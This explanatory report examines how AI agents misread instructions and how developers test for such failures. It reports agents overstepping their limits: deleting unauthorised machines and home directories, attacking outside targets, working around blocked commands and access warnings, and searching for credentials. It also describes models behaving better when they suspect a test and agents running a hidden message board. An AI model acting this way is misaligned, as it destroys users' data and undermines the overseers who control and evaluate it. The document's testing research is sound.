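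In other ways, GPT-5.6 Sol overreached more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI simulated its use by staff, it took more actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user authorised it to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. It couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7, stopped the programs running on them and force-deleted working folders, possibly destroying unsaved work. OpenAI thinks such models read instructions too permissively, as if anything not clearly forbidden were allowed. It attributes the behaviour partly to the model's greater persistence, which otherwise helps an agent finish long tasks.

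After the release, some users lost files in a way that had little to do with conflicting edits. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that the model would try to redirect HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's files, to a temporary folder, and then mistakenly delete the real home directory. This usually happened when users had given the model full access without a sandbox. OpenAI responded with repairs that are quicker than retraining. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, these were new documentation, safer permission settings and additional safeguards.

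GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did considerably better. OpenAI tested it in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files or accounts. Destructive actions fell from 2.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero, and unintended outcomes of all kinds fell from 18.8 to 3.4 percent. When given a written policy on when to ask for confirmation, Sol also took no destructive actions, and its rate of unintended outcomes fell to 8.0 percent. The policy lowered Astra's rate only slightly, to 3.0 percent, so Astra had apparently already learned most of what the policy covered. But the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of any one change in training.

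Explicit instructions could still make a large difference to Astra. The UK AI Security Institute gave it simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Training hadn't taught the model to infer the restriction reliably when it was left unstated. However, Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret.

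### When the training resembles the test

A repaired model can do well on a test because it has learned to behave better or because it was trained on very similar cases. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from the training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with newer methods. In experiments, training on such scenarios improved the test results but not the results of a separate automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the test no longer detects a fault that is still present.

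OpenAI addressed the problem by writing some of the tests after Astra's training had ended. In one, a second model blocks a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the decision in 5 percent of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the agent meets a warning such as "access denied". GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way past it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. These results are better evidence that the fix carried over to new cases than a high score on material used in training, but they show that it carried over only partly.

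OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models. A monitoring model found seriously objectionable actions in 73 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 with Astra, a fall of 53 percent. However, Astra searched for login credentials more often. It also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of its good behaviour might have been a response to being tested. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion, the fall was still about 57 percent.

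A repair can also wear off as developers train the model for other purposes. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through a further round of reinforcement learning, but that round was also aimed at making the model less harmful. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that proposed training repairs for ten kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic didn't test whether those repairs would last through extensive training on unrelated tasks, such as programming. If they don't last, a company would have to rerun its old tests after each new round of training, as a team does after editing a prompt.

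## Searching for misunderstandings before users meet them

A test built from a past failure can show whether that failure has returned. To find failures that nobody has reported, developers need a way to choose other situations to test. Engineers who test computer chips and self-driving vehicles have long faced the same problem, and many use coverage-driven verification, which tracks the kinds of situation their tests have and haven't reached.

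### How a coverage map works

In Foretellix's *Coverage-driven alignment*, Yoav Hollander, who helped originate the method, proposes using it on AI models. Testers first name the dimensions on which situations vary. For a vehicle, these might be the weather, the type of road and the behaviour of other drivers. Each dimension has a few possible values, such as rain or snow for the weather, and each combination of values is a cell in the map. A program generates random cases, runs the system on them, and records how many cases landed in each cell and how many of those failed. The cases are random because randomness is the easiest way to add variety, according to Foretellix's *Verification, coverage and maximization* (2016).

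Nobody can test every combination, since ten dimensions with four values each have 1,048,576 of them. Hollander therefore suggests starting with pairs of dimensions and letting the others vary at random. Ten dimensions form 45 pairs with 16 cells each, or 720 cells in total, and every test counts towards 45 of them. About 4,800 random tests would put some 300 in each cell. If a cell has no failures in 300 tests, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1 percent.

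Random tests can still miss failures that depend on rare combinations. If a failure needs particular values on six of the ten dimensions, like the interactions among half a dozen subsystems that worried Wentworth, a random test triggers it on average once in 4,096 tries, so a run of 4,800 tests has a 31 percent chance of missing it.

The map also shows where a low failure rate is weak evidence because testing is incomplete. In Hollander's made-up example, the cell with the lowest failure rate, 0.5 percent, has received only 23 percent of its planned tests.

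After a failure, testers vary its details to see which similar cases also fail. They repair the whole group of failures, then retest with new random cases of the same kind that were not used in the repair. Hollander expects the method to work less well on a system that tries to cheat the tests. It is better suited to finding misunderstandings, because an agent that misunderstands is still trying to comply.

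### The Slack instruction on a map

In a July 2026 post for Foretellix, Hollander drew such a map for the OpenAI model that published its results on GitHub despite an instruction to post them only to Slack. The map has four dimensions that testers can control. Hollander lists the values for the source of the instruction and the place in the run. The values below for the other two dimensions are examples.

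| Dimension | Possible values | The incident |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the competing instruction | The system's owner; the task's own documents; unrelated text the agent comes across | The task's own documents |
| Type of conflict | A ban against a routine step; two different deadlines; two different formats | A ban against a routine step |
| Reversibility of the action | Easy to undo; costly to undo; permanent | Permanent, because others had read the results |
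| Place in the run | Early; middle; late | Late |

Testers can't control everything that matters, so they also record what the agent does, including whether it announces what it is doing. It might get past a barrier by exploiting a vulnerability, splitting a forbidden act into innocent-looking steps, or using a permitted route in an unintended way. Testers then check whether the agent obeyed the higher authority, pointed out the conflict, or did neither.

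Four dimensions with three values each have 81 combinations. Testing every combination 300 times would take 24,300 runs, but testing every pair of values 300 times would take only 2,700. The difference matters when a model can spend an hour on a single step.

Hollander gives another case that belongs in the same cell as the incident. A user tells a coding agent to prepare a software release but not to publish it, and the project's release instructions end with the command to publish it. OpenAI's replay of its model's past failures wouldn't have covered this case.

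### Forty-seven prompts and none

The Model Spec already had rules for both parts of the problem. An explicit instruction from the system's owner outranks text in the task, and a model with unclear instructions should ask before taking a costly or irreversible action. So Hollander looked for these rules in the public test suite that OpenAI had released four months earlier. The suite has 596 prompts for 225 clauses of the Model Spec, between two and three per clause on average.

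The general clause on whose instructions take priority has 47 prompts. The contested case falls under a different clause, which says that users may implicitly delegate authority to the output of tools, and that clause has no prompts. The four clauses on controlling side effects and the two on confirming irreversible actions have none either.

In an easy conflict from Guo and Wolfe, a developer allows only one haiku and a user asks for three, so the developer's instruction takes priority. The contest's directions were harder to rank because OpenAI had asked the model to enter the contest, which gave those directions some authority.

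Hollander's count covers only the public suite. Guo and Wolfe explain that this suite tests text conversations, mostly simple everyday ones, and that OpenAI uses other, internal tests to measure how agents behave. The zeros therefore don't show that OpenAI never tested these clauses. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its existing pre-deployment tests didn't catch the failures in this trial, so any internal tests of the clauses evidently weren't enough.

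An overall score doesn't measure compliance with clauses that have no prompts. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Model Spec on 87 percent of the public prompts, and it would have scored the same if it had broken every one of those clauses.

### Searches that use models

People soon run out of ideas when they write tests by hand. In 2022 Microsoft described AdaTest, in which a person and a language model search for failures together. The person supplies a few examples that the system under test handles correctly. The model generates hundreds of similar ones, and the person reviews those most likely to fail and keeps the valid ones. The kept examples guide the next round, so the search moves from passing cases towards failures. With AdaTest, experts found about five times as many failures per minute as with an established method.

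AdaTest also showed why a repair needs new tests. A program that classified text as positive, negative or neutral wrongly labelled some statements about immigration as negative. After retraining on those examples, it labelled almost all statements about immigration as neutral, including some that really were negative. New tests exposed this, and a second round of training corrected both errors.

*SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts to check 16 models against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found consistent discrepancies. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a model repeatedly rewrites a harmless instruction, sometimes by leaving out a detail, until an agent does something harmful that its user didn't intend. Because the model learns from each failed attempt and keeps trying, this method can show that a failure is possible but not that users will often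 encounter it.

Other researchers systematically vary what instructions leave unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) uses 69 families of tasks based on real incidents in deploying and running software. Each family varies how clear the aim is, how clearly the instruction identifies its target, and how much damage a mistake could do, while the safe action stays the same. Across five agent set-ups, unclear targets accounted for most actions on the wrong target. Signs that a mistake would be damaging had only a weak effect on what the agents did.

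*AM-Bench* (2026) compares gaps in an instruction's constraints, goal and background context.

| What is unclear or missing | Completed runs that broke the intended constraints | All runs that finished and complied |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 77.5% | 16.8% |
| Goal | 5.6% | 18.7% |
| Context | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The figures imply that agents finished about three-quarters of the tasks with unclear or missing constraints but only about a fifth of those with goal gaps, even though the three gaps look similar in the last column. An unclear goal tends to stop the work, which the user will notice, while a missing constraint tends to produce finished work that breaks a limit the user had in mind. Agents succeeded more often with ambiguous constraints than with any other ambiguous element, but they succeeded least often when the constraints were missing altogether, a difference that testers would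 miss if they averaged the two.

### Disagreement as a sign of an unclear instruction

If several capable models read the same instruction and act differently, the instruction may be unclear. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* to look for weak points in the rules that companies write for their models.

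Researchers took 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. For example, one request asks for an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson. Adding variants that leaned towards one value or the other brought the total to over 410,000 scenarios. Twelve models from four companies answered them, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 according to how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers used the standard deviation of the scores to measure disagreement. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

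Zhang and colleagues then had three models judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. In a random sample of scenarios, the judges flagged all five answers 1.1 percent of the time. The rate was 5.1 percent in scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Within that second group, it rose from 0.7 percent at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7 percent at the highest. If five different answers all seem to break the Spec's rules, the rules may contradict each other.

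Disagreement therefore narrows the search, but in about 95 percent of the high-disagreement scenarios at least one answer passed. The judges weren't very consistent either, with any two agreeing on 68 to 77 percent of the answers. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because leaving out established science made it less accurate. Zhang and colleagues see such splits as further evidence that the rules are unclear.

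*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a way to measure the ambiguity of a single rule. A panel of model judges decides whether various actions comply with the rule, and the measure is the entropy of their verdicts. Entropy is zero if all the judges agree and reaches its maximum of one bit when they split evenly. Developers can then reword the rule, or tell the judges how to interpret it, and measure again.

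Zhang and colleagues' scenarios concern conflicts between values, which are rare in requests to coding agents. For ordinary tasks, researchers can compare several runs of the same agent. *LHAW* (2026) removes details from a complete task and compares how the runs end. A missing detail didn't matter if every run still succeeds, and was essential if every run fails. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) uses the differences between runs to work out what a prompt left unspecified and repairs the prompt.

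However, agreement doesn't prove that an instruction is clear. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the judges found that the Model Spec required them to present such views. If nothing in a project mentions the backup program, every run may delete the program's settings file. Comparing runs reveals a gap in the instructions only when the agent's behavior varies, so it misses gaps that the agent fills with the same wrong assumption each time.

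### Forecasting rare failures

Even a thorough search tests far fewer requests than a popular product receives. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small sample of requests how a model would respond to the riskiest request in a much larger sample. They estimated the probability that each request would produce a particular unwanted output. That probability can be above zero even if no output in the test was bad.

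Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁵, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a fifth, and the method assumes it will shrink by another fifth with each further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then have a probability of about 10⁻³·², or one in 1,600, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 360. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest values in the sample, after transforming the values so that this pattern forms a straight line.

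Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on multiple-choice questions about topics such as seeking power. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer but not to certify a low failure rate. They also assumed that future requests would resemble the sample.

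The method forecasts one behaviour that somebody has already named, whereas the Good-Turing estimate covers all unseen kinds of failure together. The method also needs an automatic check for that behaviour. A program can check whether an agent deleted a certain file, but checking whether the agent acted on a misunderstanding of its user's instructions is harder.

Several projects in 2026 tried to reduce the number of samples needed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change by giving each harmful answer less weight. An answer 100 times as likely from the altered model as from the original counts as one-hundredth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. They also found that innocent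 rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a test of one wording is weak evidence about another.

The correction works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can collapse if it doesn't. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, worked towards rare behaviour by repeatedly keeping the most extreme cases and generating variations on them. But they measured only overlong and repetitive output, and their artificial prompts don't represent real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead describes training models to make forecasts of their rare failures more accurate.

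OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method of forecasting unwanted behaviour in which a new model answers messages from past conversations and a grader counts the unwanted behaviour. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations that compared the forecasts with real use, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change, although they were better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

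OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and some serious failures could be rarer than that. OpenAI also simulated 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, with a model standing in for the files and tools. If hard-to-reverse damage were as common there as in the public coding logs, those sessions would contain about 60 cases.

### The Genie coefficient

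Schneier and Raghavan propose a "Genie coefficient" to measure the gap between request and result. The name refers to the wish-granting spirits of folklore and the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality. It would count two kinds of failure, separately and together. A "Dionysus" genie misinterprets the request. Asked to get a refund for a bad toaster, it might send the shop a legal threat on fake letterhead. A "golem" genie achieves the right goal but does damage along the way. Asked for a concert ticket, it might pose as millions of buyers and crowd out everyone else.

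An agent's interpretation would be compared with what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, which requires human judgement. Schneier and Raghavan suggest giving an agent the same request in several contexts that call for different actions. An agent that always answers the same way would fail in some of them. For example, if asked whether there is water in the refrigerator, it might mention the water in an eggplant, which could help a chemist but not a thirsty visitor.

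They would also weight failures by harm. Suppose one agent averages 20 mistakes per 1,000 tasks, and each mistake costs $5. Another averages one mistake per 1,000 tasks, but that mistake costs $10,000. The second agent has the lower failure rate but does 100 times as much damage. Weighting corrects for this only if the expensive mistake occurs during the test, and a test of 1,000 tasks has a 37 percent chance of missing it.

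The benchmark would also have to measure whether the agent does the job, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by refusing every task or asking endless questions. Schneier and Raghavan would test the same model with different tools and permissions to see which restrictions prevent harm.

Their July 2026 essay is a proposal, without a set of tasks or a scoring formula. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* already measures part of what they propose, but only for coding. It counts actions on the wrong target separately from actions that go too far, and when an agent does nothing, it records whether the agent asked, refused, postponed the work or returned an empty answer. A full Genie coefficient would have to weight failures by harm and cover other fields, such as law and medicine.

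### The dimensions nobody listed

A map covers only the dimensions that somebody thought of, and the worst failures may lie outside it. Hollander (2025) agrees that this is a serious problem and uses the term "spec bug" for "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug* gives a real example, in which a stationary delivery robot blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a road crossing. No rule covered this because nobody had realised that a stationary robot could be dangerous.

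Additional random tests might not have helped. A simulation could have included a wheelchair user and a parked robot, but without a check for blocked paths, the test would have passed. Replaying real conversations covers combinations that no tester would have listed, but somebody still has to recognise a bad answer.

Hollander replies in Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026) that many incidents should add a dimension to the map, not just another case. For example, OpenAI discovered that its agents had spent months running a hidden message board in an internal store of software packages. A narrow repair would close the message board, whereas Hollander would add a dimension for the ways agents can communicate and test the other ways too.

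Testers could use the deleted settings file in the same way. They might add a dimension for who or what depends on the thing being changed: nobody, the same project, an outside program or an outside person. Combining these four options with four actions, such as deleting, renaming, moving and reformatting, gives 16 test cases. Twelve of them, including the renamed database column, could go wrong as the original request did. The other four, in which nobody depends on the thing being changed, test whether the agent still does harmless work without asking needless questions. One incident can therefore lead testers to many related failures if they choose the right dimension.

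This reply doesn't protect whoever suffers the first incident. Testers can reduce that harm by learning from other people's accidents, as self-driving vehicle developers do by searching public accident databases. It is also unclear how well the approach transfers from vehicles to agents that accept any request. Hollander describes the proposal as reasoning by analogy, and considers the growing number of possible dimensions perhaps the hardest problem. One could test the approach by drawing a map from the incidents known by a certain date and counting how many later incidents fall inside its cells. If most fell outside, adding dimensions would be little better than repairing failures one at a time.

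## Software built from specifications: what tests and proofs can catch

Searching for misunderstandings works only if somebody can recognise a wrong result. In software, whoever writes a test decides what the right result is, and a computer can then run thousands of tests in seconds and list every failure. When one agent writes both a program and its tests, it will usually base both on the same reading of the specification, so the tests are unlikely to reveal a misreading.

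### One sentence, two programs

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates", which could mean keeping one copy of each number or dropping every number that appears more than once. The list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4 on the first reading and 1, 3, 4 on the second. A typical language model writes code for the first reading.

Suppose the numbers are tickets in a prize draw whose rules void any ticket entered twice. The company running the draw wants both copies removed, but it wrote only "remove duplicates" in the specification. The agent writes code that keeps one copy of each ticket, and then writes four tests.

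| Tickets entered | Result the agent's test expects | Result the company wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | none |
| 7, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 9 |
| none | none | none |

The code passes all four tests. It would also pass 10,000 more from the same agent, because the agent works out each expected result with the rule that the code already follows. These tests can catch slips, such as code that crashes on an empty list, but they can't show which reading the company intended. The last two tests wouldn't help even if the company had written them, since both readings give the same result when no ticket appears twice.

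A worked example would expose the error almost immediately, because anyone who knows the rules of the draw would see from the first row that ticket 2 should be gone. Using the software might also expose it, but only after somebody enters a ticket twice and somebody else notices that the ticket is still in the draw.

A second reader who sees the specification but not the code is less dependable. If nine in ten readers would keep one copy, a second reader has only a 10 percent chance of choosing the other interpretation and so revealing the ambiguity. The company would need 22 such readers for a 90 percent chance that at least one disagreed.

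### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers have long hoped that independent programmers would make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), high cost largely confined the method to safety-critical systems, but people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models produce programs cheaply.

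*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. After each program passed its own set of 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a well-tested reference program.

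Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst passed more than 99 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The published counts also show that voting among three programs would have cut failures by a factor of about 19. An average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, while two or more programs in a group of three failed together on about 37, averaged over all possible groups. If the failures had been independent, that average would have been about one. The reduction is useful, but far short of the factor of about 640 expected with independent failures.

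The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero.

Knight and Leveson attributed none of the shared faults to the wording of the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about misunderstandings. It shows that people working separately can make mistakes at the same difficult points, and a phrase with one obvious but unintended reading could easily be such a point. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. However, the most experienced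 real-time programmer in the group also made several of the shared mistakes.

The students' common faults occurred across both universities. In a follow-up analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent faults that make programs fail together. Asking an agent to write a second version in another programming language is a minor difference of this kind, so it probably wouldn't help much. Separate copies of one model are also likely to have more in common than the 27 students did.

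### Requirements that spacecraft engineers missed

Spacecraft software provides more direct evidence about specifications. Robyn Lutz (1993) analysed errors that engineers found while testing the software of Voyager and Galileo, two NASA missions to the outer planets. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the project that made the mistake likely. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarises the results. Lutz classified 87 Voyager errors and 122 Galileo errors as safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

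In about half of these cases, the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. Except for faults in the connections between components, the main human cause was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind involved missing requirements. Errors unrelated to safety more often came from the design stage. The connection faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams rather than within them.

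Testing caught these errors before launch, probably in part because it combined components and involved people other than the programmers. But testing doesn't find every gap. In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski (2003) examined 326 reports of unexpected behaviour from tests of two Mars rovers and 189 reports of critical problems on seven spacecraft already in flight. New or misunderstood requirements played a part in 65 of the test reports (20 percent) and 25 of the flight reports (13 percent).

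| What the engineers discovered | Test reports | Flight reports |
|---|---|---|
| A missing requirement, which they added to the software | 35 | 11 |
| An unexpected interaction, which they handled with a new operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| A misunderstanding, which they corrected in the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| A misunderstanding that led to no change | 22 | 4 |

In the bottom two rows, the software did what its specification required but surprised the people using it. One tester assumed that a component would reject commands that arrived while it was off, but it carried them out when it restarted, as required. In another case, "deploy" turned out to mean closing an instrument's cover. Lutz and Mikulski thought such reports were worth studying even if the software was right, because a flight controller could later make the same mistake with worse results. An AI agent that maintains the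 software could also make it.

Some of the missing requirements concerned events that nobody had foreseen. For example, after a cloud of debris temporarily blinded one spacecraft, engineers added software to cope with similar events. They could not have found that requirement by rereading the original specification.

Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, reached a similar result with 55 software incidents between 1962 and 2023, most of them in aerospace. In 40 percent, the software lacked code that could have prevented the problem, because a requirement was missing or a situation was unanticipated. Only 16 percent were traditional programming errors. These judgements were made in hindsight, when missing code is much easier to identify. They still point to a weakness in tests derived only from the requirements or the existing code, which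 are unlikely to exercise something that neither includes.

Prokop therefore recommends realistic tests under abnormal conditions. If a project builds a second version of its software as a backup, Prokop recommends basing it on different requirements and using separate tests. This would make the two versions more independent than writing them in different programming languages would. But if both sets of requirements come from the same customer, both can still omit something the customer never thought to mention.

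### A hundred chances to misread

A long specification may contain many phrases that can be misread, such as "remove duplicates". If there are n of them, and an agent reads each correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it reads them all correctly with probability pⁿ.

| Chance of reading one point correctly | All of 10 points | All of 100 points | All of 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
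| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that reads 99 points in 100 correctly therefore has a 37 percent chance of reading all of a 100-point specification correctly. The logs of real coding sessions don't give a realistic value for p, because they record the misreadings developers complained about and not the points agents read correctly.

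If a reviewer catches nine in ten of the agent's misreadings, the chance that a given point ends up wrong falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the chance of a flawless result rises from 37 to 90 percent. But if the reviewer shares half of the agent's misreadings and catches only the other half, the chance of a flawless result rises only to 61 percent.

Misreadings within one program are also often linked. If a specification uses "customer" in ten places to mean a company, an agent that takes it to mean a person will probably get all ten wrong. The table below keeps the chance of reading each point correctly at 99 percent but varies how many of the 100 points are read correctly or incorrectly together.

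| Points linked together | Chance that all 100 are right | Average misreadings in a flawed program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 90% | 10.5 |
| 100 | 99% | 100 |

In each row, programs average one misreading. When misreadings are linked, more programs have none, but those that are flawed have more of them. Linked misreadings may also be easier to repair, because correcting the meaning of "customer" once can fix ten places.

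So far, every misreading has counted as equally serious. Suppose instead that 99 of the points would each take an hour to put right, but one, such as whether a new login system keeps the existing user accounts, would take 1,000. If each point has a 99 percent chance of being read correctly, the expected loss is about 11 hours, ten of them from the 1,000-hour point. Asking the user about that point would remove about 90 percent of the expected loss, but would raise the chance of a flawless program only from 36.6 to 37.0 percent. An agent that can ask only a few questions should therefore choose them by how serious a misreading would be as well as by how unclear the wording is.

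### What a proof proves

Tests cover only the cases that somebody tries. A proof can cover every case, but it needs a formal specification, which states the requirements in a notation with an exact meaning. For the agent's reading of "remove duplicates", the formal specification might require the result to contain every number in the original list exactly once, and no others. A program verifier can then try to prove that the code meets this requirement for every possible list.

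The proof would succeed for the agent's code even though ticket 2 would still be in the draw. A proof can show that the code agrees with the formal statement without showing that the statement matches what the company meant.

A formal statement can also be wrong even after someone has chosen the right reading. Lahiri's condition for the reading the company wants is that every number in the result must appear exactly once in the original list, and every number that appears exactly once in the original list must appear in the result. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this excludes ticket 2 but accepts the result 1, 3, 4, 4, because it doesn't limit how often a number can appear in the result. A program proved to meet this condition could therefore put ticket 4 into the draw twice.

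Experts can overlook such gaps. GPT-4 wrote a formal specification for finding the elements that two lists share, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The specification also needed to require that every element found in both lists appear in the result.

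*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compares the set of input-output combinations that the user intends with the set that the formal specification allows. The specification is correct only if the two sets are the same. It is too loose if it allows something unintended, and too strict if it forbids something intended. No program can fully check whether the sets match, because only the user knows which combinations are intended.

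A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the code it covers. If another part of the prize-draw system cuts long ticket numbers to six digits, two different tickets might look identical, and the verified code would void both, as specified. According to *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Nancy Leveson listed several assumptions in 1991 that are often false for control systems, including that the specification is correct and that engineers can predict the conditions in which the software will run.

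### Checking a specification with the user

Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for automatically translating what a user wants into statements that a computer can check. These statements range from single examples to complete specifications in a specialised language. The main difficulty is checking the translation, but a user who can't read formal notation can still judge an example.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses examples in this way. It has a language model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which their results differ. It then shows the user an input with a possible result, and the user says whether the result is right. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, the user might accept [2, 3] as the answer for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. TiCoder then shows [2, 2] as a possible answer for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2,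 3]. If the user rejects it, TiCoder discards every program that keeps repeats.

In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 40 percent of AI-written code without TiCoder and 84 percent with it. They also found the work less mentally demanding with the tool. However, the study was small and used short benchmark problems. In a large project, generating enough candidate programs takes a lot of computing, and somebody has to decide which of many possible examples are worth the user's time.

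Like other methods that compare several attempts, TiCoder can miss a gap that every candidate fills the same way. If each candidate has a one in 20 chance of following the prize-draw company's reading, a set of 20 has a 36 percent chance of not including it.

Approved examples can expose faults in a formal specification before anyone writes the program. Lahiri describes a check in which the specification should accept each approved result and reject that result after a small change. In the shared-elements example, GPT-4's specification accepts the correct answer 2, 3, but it also accepts 2 alone, so it is too loose. Changing 1, 3, 4 to 1, 3, 4, 4 would likewise expose the gap in the prize-draw condition. On a set of specifications that people had already labelled, such checks found three wrong labels and two specifications with copying errors.

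This check depends on correct examples. If the agent writes them and nobody at the company reviews them, the check will accept 1, 2, 3, 4 as the right answer and reject a specification that leaves out ticket 2. The changes also have to resemble mistakes found in real programs.

In one test, language models wrote formal specifications from descriptions of code in Java projects. On a collection of hundreds of real bugs, these specifications caught one in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. A system called 3DGen translates published internet standards into a specialised language for data formats, and a separate tool then turns the translation into code with a proof that it matches. Lahiri's colleagues used 3DGen to produce code that reads the data of 20 standard network protocols. Engineers write such standards for others to implement, so the standards leave out much less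 than an ordinary request does.

### When hidden tests demand more than the task

Tests written by someone else can avoid repeating an agent's misreading, but they may enforce requirements the agent never received. This happened in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 problem reports with hidden tests that Vijayvargiya and colleagues used in their experiment on clarifying questions. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and removing those that were unclear or had unfair tests.

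OpenAI then audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4 percent of the audited tasks, or about 82. That is at least 16 percent of the 500, but the 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the whole collection because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed.

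In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem report, so a working repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the problem report didn't mention. One report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three, so an agent could repair the reported fault and still fail.

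These faults affect how to read the experiment on clarifying questions. The simulated user knew only what was in the original report, so no question could have revealed a requirement that existed only in the hidden tests. Some tasks may have remained unsolved more because of the tests than because of the agent.

Models could also pass unfair tests by reproducing answers from their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" option that the report didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. A high score could therefore partly reflect what was in a model's training data rather than how well it had understood the task.

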